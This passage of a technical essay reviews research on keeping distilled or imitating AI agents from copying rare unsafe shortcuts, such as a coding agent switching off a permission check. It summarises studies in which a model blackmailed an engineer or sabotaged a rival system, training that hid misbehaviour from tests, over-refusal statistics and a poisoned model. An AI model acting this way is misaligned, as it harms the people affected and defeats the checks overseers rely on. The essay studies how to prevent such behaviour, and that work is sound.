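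Someone still has to decide which rare actions deserve a high weight. Only 3% of the blocked updates involve anything but the routine action, so human review may be practical if a search can find them with little effort. Removing bad examples can work well. The puzzle-solving student hardly ever cheated after Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from its training data. But students can also pick up a teacher's tendencies from records that never show them, and filtering out visible actions would not prevent this.

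### Judging actions by their outcomes

Developers can sometimes use outcomes instead of a reviewer to select demonstrations. A robot developer can discard demonstrations that ended in failure. Another option is to train a policy, let it practise, and give less weight to demonstrations that resemble its failed runs. The rating network in the posterior cloning experiments used outcomes in a similar way. Selection by outcome suits tasks like picking up a banana, where failures are common and obvious within seconds.

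Keeping only the runs with good outcomes works badly in the coding example. If switching off the permission check does visible harm one time in 50, then of the roughly 100 shortcuts in a log of 10,000 blocked updates, two end badly and 98 look like quick successes. Stopping often prevents a disaster, but the log records only an unfinished task. Selecting by outcome could therefore discard every stop and keep nearly every shortcut. To avoid this, a developer needs an estimate of how dangerous the situation was, regardless of what happened next.

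### Reading unusual care as a sign of danger

The demonstrator's own behaviour can supply part of that estimate. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) starts from a problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward a demonstrator seems to be pursuing. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a person walks around both a puddle and a cliff edge. The detour alone doesn't reveal which would kill them, but people also slow down near a cliff.

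The test was a game on a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Moves sometimes go in a random direction, but the player can choose a level of care, n, that makes a move go as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The penalty for a move rises in proportion to n.

The player's choice of n shows roughly how bad they think a fall would be. Suppose, to simplify, that every slip leads to a fall, that a fall loses the player D points, and that each level of care takes away 1 point. Going from level n − 1 to level n lowers the expected loss from falling by D/2ⁿ points, so the extra care is worth it if D is more than 2ⁿ. A player who chooses level 3 therefore acts as if a fall would lose them between 8 and 16 points, while a player who chooses level 9 acts as if it would lose them between 512 and 1,024.

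Hanslope and Aitchison first tested their method on 100 runs by a computer player that followed the best policy, with 14 levels of care. The method recovered how bad falling was. One of the two researchers then played ten games, holding down a key for longer to take more care. The rewards inferred from these games varied considerably, but the penalty for falling was again large. An existing method that ignored care, given 10,000 runs, located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated this penalty.

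The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the care signal. The existing method also worked in a version of the game without random slips, and the researchers did not test their own method without the care levels. For the computer player, their method chose rewards to make each chosen action beat the next best by the widest possible margin, with a cap of 1,000 and nothing to discourage large values. A severe penalty could therefore result partly from the method's design.

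A coding agent's log has no care bar, but it may show the demonstrator reading the deployment notes, making a backup or trying a command on a copy first. A developer could treat these as signs that a situation is dangerous, give the stops there more weight and remove the shortcuts. But the absence of these signs doesn't show that a situation is safe, because a demonstrator may carelessly switch off a check when care is needed. A demonstrator may also be slow for reasons unrelated to danger, such as an unfamiliar tool or a phone call. Hanslope and Aitchison leave inferring care from ordinary behaviour, such as the speed of an action, to future work.

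### Matching the demonstrator's worst runs

Another approach changes what the imitator has to match. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst runs. If 1% of coding sessions lose 1,000 points each and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 10 points, but the CVaR is 100 for the worst 10% of sessions and 1,000 for the worst 1%.

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, measured CVaR for imitators trained with GAIL, the adversarial method that compares situation–action pairs. On most of their five simulated robot tasks, the imitators' worst runs were worse than the demonstrator's. They then added a term to GAIL's objective that penalizes the CVaR of the imitator's runs. These are the average scores in the worst 10% of runs on four of the tasks, where higher is better:

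| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | With the CVaR penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the worst 10% is only five runs. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor results. They weren't surprised, because the only randomness in these simulated tasks comes from the policy's choices. They added noise for their own experiments.

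They also proved that close imitation on average does not ensure a similar tail. If the situation–action frequencies of the demonstrator and the imitator are within a distance δ of each other, their CVaRs for the worst share α of runs can differ by δ/α or more. For the worst 1% of runs, that is 100δ. The gap can be this large because the whole difference can fall in the worst runs.

Santara and colleagues' method compares the imitator's worst runs with the demonstrator's average, whereas Lacotte and colleagues' method compares them with the demonstrator's worst runs. On a pole-balancing task, the average score in the worst 30% of runs was 294 for the demonstrator, 109 for GAIL, 163 for Santara's method and 208 for Lacotte's. On a pendulum task, none of the three methods came close to the demonstrator. The advantage of Lacotte's method became statistically significant only when the researchers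 averaged each method's best ten policies out of its last 100. They also needed 100 demonstrations, compared with one to 20 in the original GAIL work, because only the runs in the tail provide information about it.

For the coding agent, these methods would do more to prevent new harms than to remove the demonstrator's own. They never observe the true cost, so they use a substitute from the discriminator, which is high for behaviour that looks unlike the demonstrator's. A shortcut that the demonstrator takes 1% of the time looks like the demonstrator's behaviour, so its substitute cost isn't high. Lacotte and colleagues also aim for a CVaR no worse than the demonstrator's, which an imitator can achieve while taking just as many shortcuts.

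### Learning refusals from a teacher that refuses everything

With language models, a developer can choose the teacher and the prompts so that the student sees mostly the behaviour it should copy. In an extreme case, *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) taught students to refuse harmful requests using a teacher that refused nearly everything, including questions about who Larry Page is and how to clean a showerhead. The teacher was the student itself, with the model's refusal direction added to its internal activity at every token.

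The student then wrote answers to 100 harmful prompts, and training used reverse KL to move its probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss covered only 50 tokens in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues chose these by having the teacher write refusals to 160 harmless prompts and finding the tokens that the added direction made much more likely.

The students did not copy the teacher's excess. These are the percentages of 805 harmless requests that each model refused:

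| Model | Before training | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2.2 | 98.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.4 | 96.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.1 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.6 | 100 | 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the students avoided over-refusal. This is fair if they are compared with the teacher, but needless refusals by the two Qwen students rose from 18 to 32 and from 11 to 22. The students' counts are rough because they come from a search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "not recommended", which can also appear in helpful answers.

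The choice of prompts probably did much to preserve the teacher's correct refusals and remove its needless ones. The student was trained on the teacher's probabilities only for harmful requests, where refusing was right, and had no training on the harmless requests that the teacher wrongly refused. Restricting the loss to 50 tokens may also have helped. Students trained with the loss applied to the whole vocabulary did worse at mathematics and programming, but that comparison did not measure needless refusals, so it can't show how much each factor contributed.

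The restricted loss also doesn't train the student to match the teacher exactly. For each chosen token it adds q log(q/p), where p is now the teacher's probability and q the student's. This term is lowest when q = p/e, or about 37% of p. The loss omits the terms for the other tokens, which in ordinary reverse KL raise the optimal q to p. Rescaling both sets of probabilities to add up to 1 over the 50 tokens removes this effect. When Li and colleagues tried this, compliance with harmful requests fell further for three of the four students, but general ability fell for all four.

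Safety improved more in the Qwen models than in the Llama models. Average compliance with harmful requests across seven tests fell from 2.9% to 0.9% and from 4.6% to 1.5% for the Qwen models, but only from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5% for the Llama models. General ability scores changed by less than a point when the models always picked the most likely token, but at a temperature of 1 the smaller Llama model's average score fell from 60.1 to 55.6.

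Choosing the wrong tokens can make the model refuse far less often. In one variant, the researchers picked them from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers instead of the teacher's refusals. The list then consisted mostly of paragraph breaks, and after training the model complied with 75% of the requests in one test, up from 1%. The method also requires a model that can already refuse, because it makes an existing behaviour more common in the right places and could not teach a student a new kind of stop.

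### Repairing a student after distillation

A developer who downloads a distilled model usually can't repeat the distillation, because its makers rarely publish the data. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to repair the model without the original data, using pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt and a substitute collection of ordinary text.

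The good and bad answers determine which way to change the weights. The ordinary text shows how strongly each direction of change would affect the rest of the model's output. The method then takes a single step,

new weights = old weights − β (G + λI)⁻¹ g,

where g is the slope of the loss on the answer pairs, G measures the effect on ordinary text, and β and λ are settings. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the step in directions that would change ordinary text a lot and leaves it larger in directions that would hardly change it.

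Shubham and colleagues tested this on six student models with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using questions about everyday ethics and common misconceptions. Their measure of how strongly the students preferred good answers to bad ones improved by 1.6% to 8.6%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6%.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the measure is a log-odds ratio, for which zero is not a natural starting point. For the largest GPT-2 student, the ratio fell by 0.30 on both tests, which changes the odds by the same factor of about 1.35. The paper reports this as an 8.6% improvement in ethics but a 4.8% improvement in truthfulness. If zero means no preference, as it normally does, every student still favoured the false answers to the truthfulness questions after the repair.

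The study did not test refusals or let the students write their own answers. It also compared the repaired students only with the unrepaired ones, not with students that had ordinary preference training, so it doesn't show that the method's extra steps are needed. Perplexity is another average, so a small rise could hide the loss of a rare refusal. Still, the idea fits the problem well, because a pair of answers can directly favour stopping over taking a shortcut. A developer worried about other refusals could include some of them in the ordinary text, so that the method avoids changing them.

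### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Even a perfectly filtered set of demonstrations may teach less than expected. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a rival system. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of their tests. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it never took that option. After training, it still took the unethical option 15% of the time.

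The next version of the data showed the same good behaviour with better explanations. The researchers generated the answers with instructions that encouraged the model to think about its values, then removed those instructions before training. These answers more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored it. Training on the best version of this data reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

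In both cases every example showed the model acting well, so the actions alone can't explain the difference. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, since the researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results. The better answers may have differed in ways other than their reasoning, such as general quality.

An even more efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, with no such scenarios. About 3 million tokens of these conversations had the same effect as 85 million tokens of the scenarios. The most important step in producing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

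For the coding agent, this suggests keeping the demonstrator's explanation for stopping as well as the stop itself. In one record, the demonstrator fixes the script without mentioning the permission check. In another, it considers switching off the check, notes that the check protects customer data, and fixes the script instead. Both count as the routine action, but the second also teaches the agent why it should not switch off the check.

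#### How far the lesson carries

Training on scenarios close to the test also made the problem harder to see, because it lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test without reducing it on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios close to the test. The model trained on ethical advice did better on the audits too. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

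Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, was less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Some fixes do appear to carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

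These findings are compatible, because a new benchmark for a known problem is closer to the training than a new kind of situation is. The automated researchers also had public benchmarks, but a rare shortcut usually has none until somebody notices it. A developer who has taught a coding agent to respect permission checks should therefore test it on safeguards that its training didn't cover, such as spending limits or a colleague's request to wait.

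### Setting a target for each behaviour

In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that studies of distillation wrongly treat a good score on the main task as evidence that the student has kept everything else that matters. Wang proposes that developers publish a Distillation Loss Statement with each student. It would name the intended use and the abilities that matter for it, set a target for preserving each one, and report which losses the developer found and accepted. Each ability needs its own test cases, drawn from the situations where it matters. For coding agents, Wang suggests including ambiguous instructions, failed attempts and work the student itself has begun.

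The proposal measures a loss as the average difference between teacher and student. Wang acknowledges that some of a teacher's behaviour should not survive, but a measure of difference would record the removal of every shortcut as a loss. A target for a rare behaviour therefore needs a direction. For the coding agent, the targets might look like this:

| Behaviour | Target | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
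| Stops when an update needs approval | At least as often as the demonstrator | Updates that an expert judged to need approval |
| Stops when an update is safe | No more often than the demonstrator | Ordinary blocked updates |
| Unsafe shortcut | Under 0.1%, whatever the demonstrator's rate | Blocked updates with and without a deadline |
| Deletes the database | Never | Unfamiliar tasks and long sessions |

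The first two rows separate needed stops from unneeded ones because the overall stop rate doesn't distinguish them. Confirming the third target alone with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials in which no shortcut occurs.

#### Agreement with the teacher can mislead

Comparing a student's rare behaviour with the teacher's, case by case, can give the wrong answer about which student is best. Chen and Li (2026), in *Preserving rare-item recall under a storage budget*, showed this for recommender systems, which suggest items such as games or films. They used two measures to compare seven ways of compressing a large recommender (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student), in seven combinations of dataset and model. The first measure was the share of the teacher's correct rare recommendations that the student also made. The second was the share of all relevant rare items that the student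 found, whether or not the teacher had found them.

The two measures ranked 23 of 147 pairs of models differently, and they ranked different models first in three of the seven combinations. On two datasets, a small model trained without the teacher found more of the relevant rare items than the teacher did, and the teacher had missed more than half of those the small model found.

The same could happen with stops. Suppose that 100 test updates need approval and the teacher stops at 60 of them. Student A stops at 55 of those 60 and at no others. Student B stops at 45 of them and at 25 that the teacher missed. A agrees with the teacher more often, but B correctly stops at 70 updates and A at only 55. The developer needs an independent judgement of which updates require approval to see this, because the teacher's record doesn't show which stops the teacher missed.

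Chen and Li's results also suggest lowering the teacher's numerical precision as an alternative to distillation. A four-bit version of the teacher with all its dimensions kept between 95% and 103% of its rare-item recall, while the distilled students kept between 56% and 102%. On a dataset of films, a version with fewer dimensions kept 95% of the teacher's overall ranking quality but only 25% of its rare-item recall. Recommenders are much simpler than language models, so this is at most a reason to try lower precision before distilling an agent. Lower precision would presumably preserve the shortcuts as well.

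### Forecasting what a test is too small to show

Some targets are too strict to test directly. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each query is to produce a bad behaviour, then use the highest estimates in a sample to forecast what will happen with far more queries than they tested. As the sample grows, the highest probability in it tends to rise in a regular way, and they extend this trend using extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. If p is the highest probability, −log(−log p) should rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

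Suppose that the worst of 100 queries produces a shortcut one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. The negative natural log of the probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce a shortcut about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of a million about 6%. A test that ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found no shortcuts. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled.

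A developer can also use the method to look for a lost refusal, by forecasting the highest probability that the student will comply with a dangerous request. This is harder than forecasting the probability of one fixed command because compliance can take many forms, so the developer has to add up their probabilities or estimate the total from many sampled answers.

A forecast of this kind assumes that future queries will come from the same mixture as the tested ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on poisonous recipes, and it misbehaved when given a prompt about a fishing trip. A forecast based on general questions would have missed this. Developers who know where a student's bad examples came from can add similar prompts to the test sample, but if they downloaded the student, they may have to guess which prompts to add.
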